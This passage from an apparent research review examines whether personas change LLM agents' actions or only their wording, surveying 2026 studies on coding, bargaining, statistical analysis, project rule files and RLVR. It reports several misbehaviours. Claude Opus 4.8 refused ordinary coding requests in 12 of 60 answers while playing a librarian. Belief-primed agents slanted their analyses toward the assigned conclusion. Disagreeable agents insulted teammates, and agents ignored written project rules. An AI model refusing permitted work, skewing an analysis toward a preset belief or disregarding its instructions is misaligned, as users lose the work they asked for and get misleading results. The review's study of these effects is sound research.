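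As Linnea, Claude Opus 4.8 pointed out in 55 of 60 answers that it was a librarian or not a programmer. Twelve answers contained no code at all, and one of these offered to find the user three books and a database tutorial. The average share of tests passed fell from 0.92 with the neutral prompt to 0.67. GPT-5.5 with the same persona simply wrote the code. It gave no disclaimers, and its share of tests passed was 0.95 against 0.97 with the neutral prompt. (One of its answers hit the length limit and came back empty, and Salomon and colleagues left it out.)

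All 12 of Opus's refusals came on tasks that asked for new code from a specification, and it refused every time on the two such tasks in TypeScript. It never refused to repair or reorganise code that the user had supplied, though it usually added the disclaimer. In 43 answers the persona changed the wording but Opus still wrote code, and in the 12 refusals the persona changed what Opus did. The 48 answers with code passed about 84% of their tests on average, which suggests that the refusals caused much of the fall in correctness but perhaps not all of it.

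Salomon and colleagues preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and decision rules before collecting any data. The preregistered measures were output length, the similarity of repeated answers, and tests passed. Linnea was a control, included to check that a long persona with no engineering content would not affect these measures, but on Opus it did. The researchers defined the counts of disclaimers and refusals only after reading the answers. It is easy to tell when a block of code is missing, but the finding still rests on one persona and one model that nobody had singled out in advance.

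The main preregistered finding was that the personas affected output length differently on the two models. Correctness also fell by different amounts on the two models, but this result is less secure. The difference is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for similarity among answers to the same task, presumably because the refusals came from so few tasks.

Ron, the minimalist engineer, reduced the number of characters in the output by 30% on Opus and 25% on GPT-5.5. The preregistered measure, which counted tokens (the units in which models process text), fell by 33% and 23%. However, Ron's description includes a remark that his code is usually shorter than his teammates', and both models may have followed that remark rather than worked out how a minimalist would program. Maya's description has no remark about length, and with it Opus wrote 16% more than with the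 neutral prompt, while GPT-5.5 wrote 3% less. Neither engineer improved correctness, but both models already passed nearly every test.

GPT-5.5 disregarded the librarian persona, but it isn't clear that a trained habit was the cause. Every task ended with a request for a complete block of code, so the model may have put the user's explicit request above the persona. A real librarian who knew TypeScript might well have written the code too.

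### Teams that quarrel

*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) studied teams in which every agent was given the same personality. The main persona was a list of seven adjectives for low agreeableness, including "very unkind" and "very uncooperative". Teams of three wrote software for simple games, teams of five developed research ideas, and pairs bargained over the price of a product.

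To measure how the agents talked, Keluskar and colleagues had a model label the questions (Q), disagreements (D), suggestions (S) and acknowledgements (A) in their messages. They then calculated the share that were not acknowledgements:

φ = (Q + D + S) / (Q + D + S + A)

In GPT-4o's coding teams, φ rose from 0.44 to 0.93 under the disagreeable persona, and disagreements went from almost none to 45% of the labelled acts. In Claude Sonnet 4's teams, φ started higher, at 0.77, and rose to the same level. Claude's agents also became abusive, and one called a teammate an "incompetent fool". GPT-4o's agents disagreed about as often but never used hostile language.

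The next table shows how much work the teams completed. Another model judged the number of milestones, or intermediate goals, that each team reached.

| Model | Coding, default | Coding, disagreeable | Research, default | Research, disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 | 10.9 | 17.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 5.8 |

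In coding, only Grok-3's fall was statistically significant. In research, the falls were significant for every model except Claude.

Keluskar and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the teams had to produce. Code must follow the rules of its language and meet the specification, however rude the agents are to each other. The agents also wrote it through structured actions that a program parsed. These constraints narrow the range of acceptable results, which keeps much of the hostility from affecting the code. A research idea is free text, and nothing forces five hostile agents to agree on one. If nobody acknowledges a proposal, the team is unlikely to build on it.

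This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, finished code is a poor place to look for a persona's effects. But their own results only partly fit it. Claude's research milestones held up even though research ideas have no formal constraints, and Grok-3 still lost 24% of its milestones in coding, compared with 31% in research. The constraints on the code can't have been very strict either, since a model rating whether the default teams' code could run gave it only about two out of five.

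The lack of a significant fall in coding is also weak evidence that nothing happened. There were only five coding tasks, against fifteen in research. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek, the margin of error in coding is wide enough to include a fall as large as the one in research, measured relative to the spread of results. (The paper also gives two different default scores for DeepSeek's coding teams, 10.7 and 12.1, and the second would make its fall look larger.)

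Some of the damage came from how nasty the adjectives were. When Keluskar and colleagues replaced them with a politer description of someone direct, candid and sceptical of consensus, GPT-4o's research teams recovered to 8.9 milestones, close to their default. Teams using Grok-3 and DeepSeek barely recovered, reaching 12.4 and 6.1 milestones. A researcher's persona is more likely to resemble the polite version, so an emulation may not show the larger effects.

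### Accepting an offer

The bargaining experiment measured an action, because agents could agree to a price only by calling a tool to accept an offer. GPT-4o pairs reached agreement in 37% of runs by default, 1% with a disagreeable persona and 71% with a very agreeable one. Describing the persona more politely, as a candid sceptic, still reduced agreement to 16%. Claude and DeepSeek showed the same pattern.

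GPT-4o agents with the disagreeable persona still moved away from their opening offer in 90% of runs, close to the default 95%, but they almost never accepted an offer. Agents that instead received a plain order never to accept moved in only 63% of runs. The persona therefore changed the agents' final decision but left most of their bargaining unchanged.

This is a large change in tool use. But "cooperative" almost means accepting a compromise, so the agents had little to infer. An agent assigned the persona of a careful researcher has to infer much more, including whether to read more, test more or make smaller changes.

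### Conscientious and careless programmers

Keluskar and colleagues also tested two traits closer to working habits, conscientiousness (careless to organised) and openness (conventional to curious). They gave coding teams adjectives for the low or high end of each trait. Neither trait significantly changed milestones in either direction on any of the four models, and neither made the teams as argumentative as low agreeableness had.

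The results for conscientiousness do not even follow a consistent order.

| Model | Low conscientiousness | Default | High conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.7 | 12.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9 | 10.9 | 9.7 |
| Grok-3 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.8 | 10.7 | 8.8 |

Grok-3's careless teams reached more milestones than its conscientious ones. Claude's teams reached more with either persona than with none, which looks like noise.

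The agents may have kept their trained way of working whatever adjectives they were given, but the experiment can't confirm this because it counted only milestones and types of message. A careless team might have run half as many tests and still reached the same milestones, just as Badertdinov and Golubev's pairs of equally successful agents worked in measurably different ways. Counting the tests would show whether the teams differed in this way.

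### When the persona file specifies the steps

*Personality-Driven AI Agents* (Garg, M and DeLaPena, 2026) reports an Amazon study that counted the agents' steps. Fourteen software developers each improved a piece of code with three versions of a coding agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One version had no added personality. The "Cautious Guardian" was high in conscientiousness and fairly anxious, and the "Decision Builder" was open, outgoing and calm.

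The Cautious Guardian averaged 5.00 validation steps, compared with 3.00 for the default and 2.86 for the Decision Builder. It also made more than twice as many statements about risk as the default. The agents completed all 42 tasks with passing tests, so the change in style did not visibly reduce correctness. At first sight, this is exactly the effect an emulated researcher would need.

The persona files, however, contained much more than personality. They listed the behaviour that the researchers later counted, often with a number attached.

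| Measure | Default average | Cautious Guardian: file asked for | Average | Decision Builder: file asked for | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation steps | 3.00 | 4–5 | 5.00 | 2–3 | 2.86 |
| Alternatives proposed | 2.21 | 1 | 1.07 | 2–3 | 2.64 |

The averages match the orders almost exactly, so the agent didn't need to work out what a conscientious person would do. Like the instruction that made GPT-5.2 write test files for nearly every bug, this result shows that agents can depart from their defaults when told how. It can't show whether the personality description contributed anything, because no version of the agent had the description without the orders. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) is more relevant to that question because it compares personality descriptions that suggest different kinds of action.

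It is also unclear how many of the validation steps the agent carried out. The Cautious Guardian's file contained an instruction to list four or five detailed steps when the developer asked how the agent would check the result. One researcher counted validation steps in the transcripts. If the count included checks that the agent only recommended, part of the apparent change in conduct was a change in wording.

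### Taking the persona away

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) removed a persona from agents that ran for much longer. They connected coding agents to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and left them there for thirty hours without a task. A persona file described the agent as curious, easily bored, fond of exploring and unwilling to act blindly. Thirteen Claude Code agents running Claude Opus 4.7 with this file took up a wide range of activities, including stacking towers, climbing hills, laying out pictures on the ground and inventing versions of bowling and basketball.

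Five more Claude Code agents ran without the persona file and with a much shorter system prompt. Cloos and colleagues saw no clear difference between their range of activities and that of the agents with the persona file. The agents worked for a long time with tools and were free to choose what to do, so this run resembles an emulated researcher's work more than a single answer does. The result suggests that the agents' curiosity came mostly from the model and its situation.

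But the persona may have described roughly what Opus 4.7 would do on the island anyway, in which case removing it could not have changed much. A persona that preferred to sit still, or to spend thirty hours perfecting one tower, would have been a harder test. The comparison was also coarse, because a model read the agents' notes and recorded which activities appeared in them. Two agents could have the same list and spend their time quite differently.

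Changing the model made a much larger difference. Cloos and colleagues gave the same persona to five agents using GPT-5.5 in Codex and five using Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code. Both groups took up far fewer activities, and only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time resting or working on their own files. The persona describes a character who loves exploring and gets bored easily, so trained habits could have overridden it. But Cloos and colleagues did not run these models without the persona, and it may have made them more adventurous than they would otherwise have been. The harness also changed with the model, so it may account for some of the difference.

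Other text in the prompt did affect what the Claude agents did. One agent had noted that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of this from its notes and asked it to build as many five-cube towers as possible, its average fell from six towers to two. Losing a useful fact is different from losing a personality, but the result makes it unlikely that the persona had no effect only because the agent ignored its files.

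### Beliefs that change an analysis

The best evidence that a persona can change a tool-using agent's choices comes from an experiment in statistical analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave Claude Code agents a dataset, a research question and a short paragraph stating a belief. For example, some agents were assigned the belief that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and others were assigned the opposite belief. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and told none to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. There were 20 agents for each belief on each of four questions.

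On the immigration question, agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite effects. Their average estimates differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the difference between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship, a smaller difference remained, which must have come from the agents' choices. These results exclude analyses in which a separate AI reviewer found a major error.

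In the logs, agents in favour of immigration had about twice the odds of measuring it by new arrivals, which tended to give positive results. They were less likely to use the total number of migrants in a country, which tended to give negative ones. Two agents with opposite beliefs saw nearly the same negative estimate early on. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and planned further adjustments.

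The effect also grew during the run. Agents with opposing personas had nearly identical results in the first round, so a one-round experiment would have shown almost no effect. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds, and diverged further when the agents chose which model to report. A persona can fade as tool output accumulates, but here each new result gave the agent another chance to react in character.

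The 72% figure measures how much of the human difference the agents matched, not how much closer a persona brought an agent to a particular person. On a scale of statistical significance, the agents' difference was nearly nine times as large as the human one. The personas moved the agents in the right direction but made them much more partisan on this measure than the people they resembled. The experimenters also fixed the number of rounds and models, so the study doesn't show when an agent with a given persona would stop.

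Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a much weaker effect of belief. They ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models and three datasets, again using agents with tools. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible shifted its conclusions only modestly, and instructions to look for supporting evidence had a much larger effect. Depending on the dataset, the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most strongly worded of these instructions than under the most sceptical persona.

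The two studies may differ because one required its agents to search more. Miao and colleagues required a hundred models from each agent, and their agents barely differed at first. Bertran and colleagues left each agent to run its own analysis, so many may have stopped before a belief could have much influence. They also told every agent which quantity to estimate, but that probably doesn't explain the results, because Miao and colleagues still found a similar difference when they did the same. Nobody has tested the effect of search length directly, and the two studies also used different models and questions.

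### Actions, wording or neither

The main results can be sorted by what the persona changed.

| Outcome | Persona | Agent or model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed actions | Librarian | Claude Opus 4.8 | No code in 12 of 60 answers |
| Changed actions | Low agreeableness | GPT-4o in bargaining | Agreements fell from 37% to 1% |
| Changed actions | Opposing beliefs | Claude Code and Codex | Different analyses and conclusions |
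| Changed wording | Librarian | Claude Opus 4.8 | Disclaimer followed by code in 43 answers |
| Changed wording | Low agreeableness | Claude Sonnet 4 in coding | Hostile messages, similar milestones |
| No clear change | Librarian | GPT-5.5 | Code as usual, without disclaimers |
| No clear change | High or low conscientiousness | Four models in coding | No significant change in milestones |
| No clear change | Curious explorer, removed | Claude Opus 4.7 | Similar range of activities |

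Some results are hard to classify. Ron's code was shorter, so the model's output changed, but single answers can't show whether the model also worked differently. When a research team's product is a piece of writing, worse discussion is hard to separate from worse work. Claude Sonnet 4's coding teams might belong in the first group, but no one counted their edits and tests.

Personas changed actions most clearly where the task left a choice open, such as whether to accept a price or how to measure immigration. When the user asked for a specific product, the models usually delivered it. Opus's refusals as Linnea are the main exception. On the island, the agent could choose almost everything it did, but it probably would have done most of what fit its persona anyway.

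This pattern helps to explain why GPT-5.5 ignored the librarian, but not why Opus didn't. Salomon and colleagues suggest that Opus may have had more training in role-play, may give more weight to the system prompt, or may be more inclined to treat a described character as a person. All three would produce the same refusals, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right. The persona selection model could be reconciled with the behaviour of either GPT-5.5 or Opus, so it doesn't resolve the question either.

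How a persona affects an agent's work seems to depend on the combination of model, persona and task, not just on whether the model is Claude or one of OpenAI's. When Miao and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with GPT-5.4 in Codex, opposing beliefs again led to opposing results. A disagreeable persona made GPT-4o's research teams perform much worse, while Claude's performed about as before. No experiment has yet varied model, persona and task together.

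The effect of personas on working habits remains almost untested. None of these studies measured how long a coding agent read before its first edit, or how often it ran its tests, under a persona that described a person without specifying those behaviors. The Maya and Ron personas would suit such an experiment if someone removed the remark about Ron's short code and gave the models a repository and tools.

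## Do descriptions of conduct work better than descriptions of character?

Trained habits may sometimes seem to override a persona because the persona is vague. If so, a persona that describes actions should change an agent's work more than one that describes traits.

### One game with three stories

*The Story Shapes the Agent* uses three text games built to test whether a persona keeps its effect when the task changes. In one, a student traces a disease outbreak on a tropical island. In another, a support engineer looks for a computer fault, and in the third, a detective investigates a theft in a mansion. Apart from the story, the games are nearly identical. Each has four stages and six locations, and at every turn the agent can read a document, talk to someone, run a test or move. It can use each source only once per stage.

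The researchers wrote ten personas of about 80 words, each describing a style of learning. Examples include a conversational learner, a careful reader, a hands-on tester and a big-picture thinker. The wording was the same in every game. Three models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B) played seven scenarios of each game three times with each persona, for 1,890 sessions in total. These models are old by current standards, so the results are limited evidence about habits from recent agent training.

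The story had a large effect on what the models did. GPT-4o spent 29% of its actions talking in the disease game, 18% in the mansion and only 6% in the computer game, where it mostly read documents. The other two models showed the same pattern. Talking more wasn't always a good strategy, since GPT-4o agents that talked more in the disease game succeeded less often. Replacing the action names with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA did not remove the pattern, so the models were responding to the story and not just to the names.

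### What the shares of variance mean

The researchers compared the influence of story and persona by calculating how much of the variation between sessions each accounts for. The method is easiest to follow with invented figures for the share of actions spent talking.

| | Conversational persona | Bookish persona | Story average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease game | 45% | 35% | 40% |
| Computer game | 15% | 5% | 10% |
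| Persona average | 30% | 20% | 25% |

The four results differ from the overall average of 25% by 20, 10, 10 and 20 points. The squares of these differences add up to 1,000, the total variation. Each story average is 15 points from the overall average, so the story accounts for 4 × 15² = 900, or 90% of the total. Each persona average is 5 points away, so the persona accounts for 4 × 5² = 100, or 10%.

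In the real games, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much variance as the persona in how often agents read, talked and tested. (Moving was less one-sided, and on Llama the persona explained slightly more of it than the story did.)

A ratio like this can make personas look weaker than they are. In the invented computer game, the conversational persona triples talking but still explains little of the total, because the two stories are so far apart. The ratio would have been lower if the researchers had chosen three stories that were more alike.

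The real personas also had large effects within a single story. They explained up to 64% of the variance in the computer game, and success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. These results are more relevant than the ratio of 5 to 31 for someone emulating one researcher on one kind of work, because the story would hardly change.

The researchers also trained a classifier to predict an agent's persona from 16 measures of its behaviour. It was right about 32% of the time when trained and tested on the same story, but only 10.4% of the time when tested on a different one. Guessing would give 10%. However, for four of the six combinations of training and test story, the classifier labelled between 71% and 97% of sessions as the conversational persona. Agents talk much more in the disease game whatever their persona, so a classifier trained on the computer game may label nearly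 all of them as conversational. The 10.4% is therefore weak evidence that personas have no detectable effect on behaviour in a new story.

### Behavioural anchors

A second measure allows for these differences between stories. For each persona and story, the researchers calculated how far the agent's behaviour shifted from the average for that story, then checked whether it shifted in the same way in the other stories. A consistency score of 1 means the persona shifted behaviour in the same way everywhere, and a score near 0 means the shifts were unrelated. Averaged over the three models, the conversational persona scored highest, at 0.44, while the big-picture thinker scored −0.13.

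The researchers attribute the difference to behavioural anchors, which are phrases that map directly onto an available action. "Prefers learning through conversation" maps onto talking, but "high-level thinking" doesn't match any of the actions on offer. Personas with more anchors did score higher on consistency, but the researchers counted anchors by looking for behaviour that differed in the same direction in every game, so a strong correlation was close to guaranteed.

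A better test changed the persona's wording. The original conversational persona "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion". The researchers rewrote this as "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making" and ran 63 sessions of GPT-4o with each version. Consistency fell from 0.22 to 0.01 with the rewrite. In all three games, agents with the rewritten persona also talked less, relative to the average, than those with the original.

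The percentage drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the original score of 0.22 was already hard to distinguish from chance. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels at random, 5% of the scores were above 0.33. The same persona scored 0.80 on Llama, so Llama would have been a better model for the test. The rewritten version is also full of academic jargon, which may have been harder for GPT-4o to interpret. Testing a plain version without an action, such as "values other people's views", would show whether the jargon or the missing action caused the drop.

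Rewriting a second persona, which examines every source once, lowered consistency by 57%, from 0.86 to 0.37. But elsewhere the paper gives that persona a score of about zero on GPT-4o, without explaining the discrepancy.

Adding action words to a persona does not always strengthen it. The quick, intuitive persona contained none of the action words the researchers counted, yet it ranked second for consistency. The persona that examines every source contained four but ranked ninth, because those words pointed to every kind of action. Action words seem to help when they distinguish the persona from other ways of doing the task.

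The researchers then tried direct orders, telling GPT-4o to devote at least 60% of its actions to reading, talking or testing. The chosen action became more common in eight of nine combinations of order and game, by an amount that depended on the story. In the mansion game, the order to test had no effect, which a vague persona can't explain. The researchers suggest that agents there were already testing as much as they could. But tests made up only about 19% of GPT-4o's actions in that game by default, so either the limit on reusing sources made the order impossible to follow or the agents didn't follow it.

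### Attitudes and intentions about risk

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used personas that fall between describing a trait and giving an order. Each persona stated an attitude to risk and what the person intends to do when a choice involves risk. None mentioned the task, so the agent had to apply the intention to the task on its own.

The task was a game with nine locations. Location 1 was worth 1 point, location 2 was worth 4, and so on up to 81 points for location 9, but a predator was more likely to attack at the higher locations. An attack cost 10 points, and agents had to learn the chances over 120 rounds. Okada and colleagues tested eight personas with 50 agents each, all using Llama 3.3 70B, and fitted this formula to the choices of each of the 400 agents:

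value of a location = V · r^θ − (1 − V) · 10^θ

Here r is the reward, V is the agent's current learned estimate of its chance of escaping attack, and θ measures its appetite for risk. At θ = 1, the value is the average payoff. Suppose location 3 is 90% safe and location 8 is 40% safe. An agent with θ = 1 values them at 7.1 and 19.6, so it prefers location 8. An agent with θ = 0.33 values them at about 1.6 and 0.3, so it prefers location 3.

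Bolder personas had a higher fitted θ, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across the five personas that formed a scale from cautious to bold. In a later experiment, the average location agents chose was 3.1 with a cautious persona, 4.5 with a neutral one and 7.2 with a bold one. Agents without a persona averaged 4.3, so personas could shift their choices in either direction from the default.

The personas were much less accurate in how far they shifted the agents' behavior. All 50 agents given a persona that ended "When a choice involves risk, you lean toward the safer option" stayed at location 1 in every round. Another persona described someone who chooses the highest average payoff, which corresponds to θ = 1, but the agents behaved very cautiously, with an average θ of 0.33. Okada and colleagues then used it as their cautious persona. An emulation needs the right amount of caution as well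 as the right direction, and experimenters would have to check the amount against the original's choices.

The experiment also only partly supports the idea that descriptions of conduct work better than descriptions of character. In a smaller comparison, plain labels such as "a moderately risk-tolerant person" produced as wide a range of behaviour as the statements of attitude and intention. Broad personality statements produced a narrower range, with θ running from 0.07 to 0.92 instead of from 0 to about 1.35. A description seems to work better when it concerns the choice the agent will face, whether it names a trait or an intention. Such a description is harder to write for research, which involves many kinds of choice.

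### Rules in project files

Coding agents already receive many descriptions of conduct. Software projects often contain a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of a session. The file lists rules such as how to name things and which tests to run.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared such rules with the code that agents later produced in real projects. They could check 2,053 rules against at least one relevant change. Agents always followed 54.4% of these rules and never followed 37.3%, and the average compliance rate was 59.8%. These figures are rough because half the rules had three or fewer relevant changes, and about three in ten of the checking programs they inspected by hand did not test the rule correctly.

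Rules about the development process had one of the lowest averages, at 34.0%, but only 50 of them could be checked, and the difference from other kinds of rule disappeared in stricter analyses. Many rules about how to work leave no trace in the finished code. If a file includes "run the linter" (a program that looks for common mistakes), the code doesn't show whether the agent ran it. Checking the rules that matter most to an emulation, such as reading before editing, would also require a record of the agent's actions.

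Agents can also miss a rule that opposes no habit. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) put a trivial rule in the project file, telling agents to begin every new or modified function with a particular comment. Agents without the rule never wrote the comment. With the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included it in 60% to 68% of functions, depending on how McMillan arranged the file. Making the file longer, moving the rule or adding a contradictory instruction made no detectable difference. This fits the earlier comparison of harnesses, in which Claude 4 Sonnet checked its work about as often with a short prompt as with a long one.

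The task affected how often agents followed the rule more than the file did. They followed it in 71% of functions when building a dashboard but in 45% when reworking a sidebar. The story similarly affected obedience to direct orders in the text games.

Compliance also fell as a session went on. On average, each additional function lowered the odds that the agent would include the comment by 5.6%, which would reduce a 75% chance to about 63% after ten more functions. McMillan noticed this pattern only after looking at the data. The decline was steep on one task and absent on another. The median session had only 14 turns, so these results are weak evidence about work that lasts for hours.

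In longer runs, compaction can drop a rule when it shortens the agent's history. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that the agent may then do what the rule prohibited.

Models may follow a rule for longer if it tells them what to do rather than what not to do. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 of a conversation to 20% at turn 25, while compliance with a rule to include an ID number stayed at 100%. This result would favour wording an instruction as "read the whole file first" rather than "don't edit early". But at least one model's compliance barely declined, and in a large study of coding agents, rules that required an action failed about as often as rules that prohibited or limited one.

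### When a rule opposes a habit

That larger study, *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to testing whether rules override habits. An agent that follows a rule might have done the same thing without it. To check this for some rules, Huang and colleagues ran tasks without the rule on nine models, and labelled the rule as opposing the default when at least five of them shared a behaviour that went against it. They labelled the other rules by hand. They then tested 12 models on 60 multi-turn coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules.

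The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of all rules, and between 66.1% and 78.6% of those that opposed the default. Every model's rate was lower for rules that opposed the default than for all rules, by 5.8 points on average. This understates the difference, because the overall rate includes the rules that opposed the default, which account for about half of the verdicts. The models followed about 72% of the rules that opposed the default and about 84% of the rest, a gap of about 12 points.

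When a rule conflicts with a habit, models therefore usually follow the rule, but they follow the habit in more than a quarter of cases. The true share may be higher, since a model without the common habit has nothing to override. The main weakness is the scoring, because another language model helped to decide 86.8% of the verdicts. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with a different model, the two agreed on only 62% of a sample. However, the gap was larger among verdicts that came from automatic checks alone.

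Rules for a whole method of working are harder to assess. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, gave the same agent eight written methods for solving problems. Together, the runs solved 305 of 500 bugs, more than any one method solved alone. This suggests the text changed how the agent worked, but repeated runs of one method would also solve somewhat different sets of bugs. The count also doesn't show how closely the agent followed each method.

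Developers can also enforce conduct with software. *TDD Governance for Multi-Agent Code Generation via Prompt Engineering* (2026) describes a system that blocks new code until a failing test exists, so the agent must write the test first. This works regardless of the model's habits, but only for conduct that software can detect.

### Turning "a careful theorist" into rules

Suppose a persona describes an invented researcher as "a careful theorist who distrusts any result without an explanation". Almost nothing in that description corresponds to an action an agent can take with its tools. Someone who knew the researcher well might replace it with four rules.

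| Rule | Habit it may oppose | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first edit, read every file that uses the code in question. | Editing early | Compare the files read with the time of the first edit |
| Before each experiment, write down the expected result and the reason for it. | Running things to see what happens | Look for a note before each run |
| After an unexpected result, write two possible explanations and run a test that separates them before changing anything. | Editing again after every failure | Look for a test between the failure and the next edit |
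| After three wrong predictions in a row, stop and report that the theory has failed. | Pressing on to a finished result | Read the last message |

An agent can act on each of these four rules, and an experimenter can tell whether it did. If the agent still edits immediately, vague wording can't explain the failure, which then looks much more like trained habits overriding the persona. Full compliance may still be uncommon. If the agent followed each rule in 72% of runs and its failures were independent, it would follow all four in about 27% of runs.

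The rules also leave out most of what made the theorist careful. Suppose the theory predicts that a new training method will halve a model's false statements, and the experiment shows that it does. An agent following the rules carries on, because the prediction came true. But the theorist might notice that false statements also halved on questions the method shouldn't affect, and suspect a fault in the scoring program.

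One could add a rule about checking unaffected questions. In the next project, the theorist might realise that the theory is about deliberate lies but the experiment also counts honest mistakes, so no result could support the theory. A rule could cover that too, but only after someone had seen the problem, because each new rule records a judgement the original theorist has already made.

The rules can also apply where the theorist would ignore them. If a missing bracket caused a crash, for example, the theorist would just add the bracket, but an agent following the rules would treat the crash as an unexpected result, write two explanations for it and design a test.

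When no rule covers a case, the agent has to rely on its default judgement or on whatever the description of the theorist's character calls up. That is a reason to keep the description alongside the rules, though nobody seems to have tested whether it helps. An experimenter could give agents the rules alone, the description alone or both, and compare their decisions with the theorist's in cases the rules don't cover.

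## Is reinforcement learning the cause?

Even a well-worded persona may fail if the agent's training has weakened the effect of personas in general. People who expect trained habits to override a persona usually blame reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Testing this requires models that differ in little except their training. Oh and colleagues ran such a test, but only on mathematics, short programming problems and role-play, without tools.

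### The persona stability score

Oh and colleagues first compared models that developers had already released. Each model solved 500 competition mathematics problems as 16 characters, including a physics professor, a carpenter, a kindergartener and someone described as dumb. The persona stability score compares the model's worst persona with its best:

persona stability score = (accuracy with the worst persona) / (accuracy with the best persona)

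Llama 3.3 70B solved 67.48% of the problems as the dumb character and 72.60% with its best persona, so its score is 0.93. A score of 1 would mean that the persona did not affect accuracy.

| Family | Reinforcement learning | Stability score, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | RLVR for the largest; the others learned by imitating large Qwen3 models | 0.88, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96, 0.97 |
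| Gemma 3 | A mixture of rewards | 0.50, 0.70, 0.87, 0.92 |
| Llama 3 | No RLVR | 0.50, 0.71, 0.93 |

The Qwen3 family has the highest scores, which fits the idea that RLVR makes models less sensitive to personas. But scores also rise with size in the Llama family, which had no RLVR, so greater ability may be part of the explanation. It is probably not the whole explanation, because the smallest Qwen3 model and Llama 3.1 8B both solve a little under half of the problems but score 0.88 and 0.71. However, these two models differ in much more than RLVR, and the small Qwen3 model never had RLVR itself.

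Higher accuracy can raise the score even if personas still affect how the model solves problems. Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of problems with one persona and 60% with another, for a score of 30/60 = 0.5. If training makes each passing attempt ten times as likely relative to failing ones, the success rates become 3 / (3 + 0.7) = 81% and 6 / (6 + 0.4) = 94%, and the score rises to 0.86. The model could still solve the problems in different ways with each persona.

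A low score isn't always a fault either, because a model playing a dumb character should get more answers wrong. Oh and colleagues also had another model judge which of two solutions sounded more like a kindergartener's. The judge chose Llama 3.1 8B's solution over the much larger Qwen3 32B's in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen3's in 33.0%, with the rest tied. This suggests that RLVR might make a model less likely to stay in character, but again the two models differ in many other ways.

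### One model trained in several ways

The controlled runs avoid this problem. Oh and colleagues started every run from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used the same set of school mathematics problems. They trained some copies with RLVR and others with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written solutions. The starting model had already been through assistant training, so the comparison measures what further training adds.

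They then tested the copies on the competition problems and on PersonaGym, a role-play test in which other models rate the answers on a five-point scale. PersonaGym's consistency score measures whether the model keeps its assigned identity when questioned.

| Further training | Personas in the training prompts | Accuracy | Stability score | PersonaGym consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.5% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
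| RLVR | No | 46.8% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| RLVR | Yes | 47.1% | 0.818 | 3.41 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary solutions | No | 34.6% | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary solutions | Yes | 34.2% | 0.880 | 2.88 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions rewritten in character | Yes | 37.4% | 0.591 | 3.31 |

Plain RLVR lowered consistency by only 0.13, while plain fine-tuning lowered it by 0.66, which suggests that RLVR isn't the main cause of weak personas. The smaller drop may just be noise. All the PersonaGym scores in the paper are multiples of 1/32, as they would be if two judges each gave a whole-number rating to 16 personas. In that case, the 0.13 drop is a net change of four points over 32 ratings.

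RLVR with personas in the prompts raised consistency above its starting level, even though the reward depended only on the final answer. A copy fine-tuned to reproduce ordinary solutions lost consistency even with personas in its prompts, presumably because it was learning to disregard them. When the solutions were in character, consistency rose. The text a model trains on therefore seems to matter more than whether it learns by reinforcement or imitation. This may explain the RLVR result, because in RLVR the model trains on its own attempts, which are already partly in character when the prompt includes a persona.

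Training models to imitate other models gives a similar result. A student that learned from Qwen3 32B, which was trained with RLVR, scored 3.12, while a student that learned from Llama 70B, which was not, scored 2.72. If persona loss came mainly from RLVR and passed from teacher to student, the first student should have scored lower.

The controlled runs also weaken the evidence from comparing released models. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the stability score more than plain RLVR did, partly because it lowered the best persona's accuracy. On easy programming problems, plain RLVR slightly lowered the score, from 0.741 to 0.721. The high scores of the Qwen3 family may therefore come from something other than RLVR.

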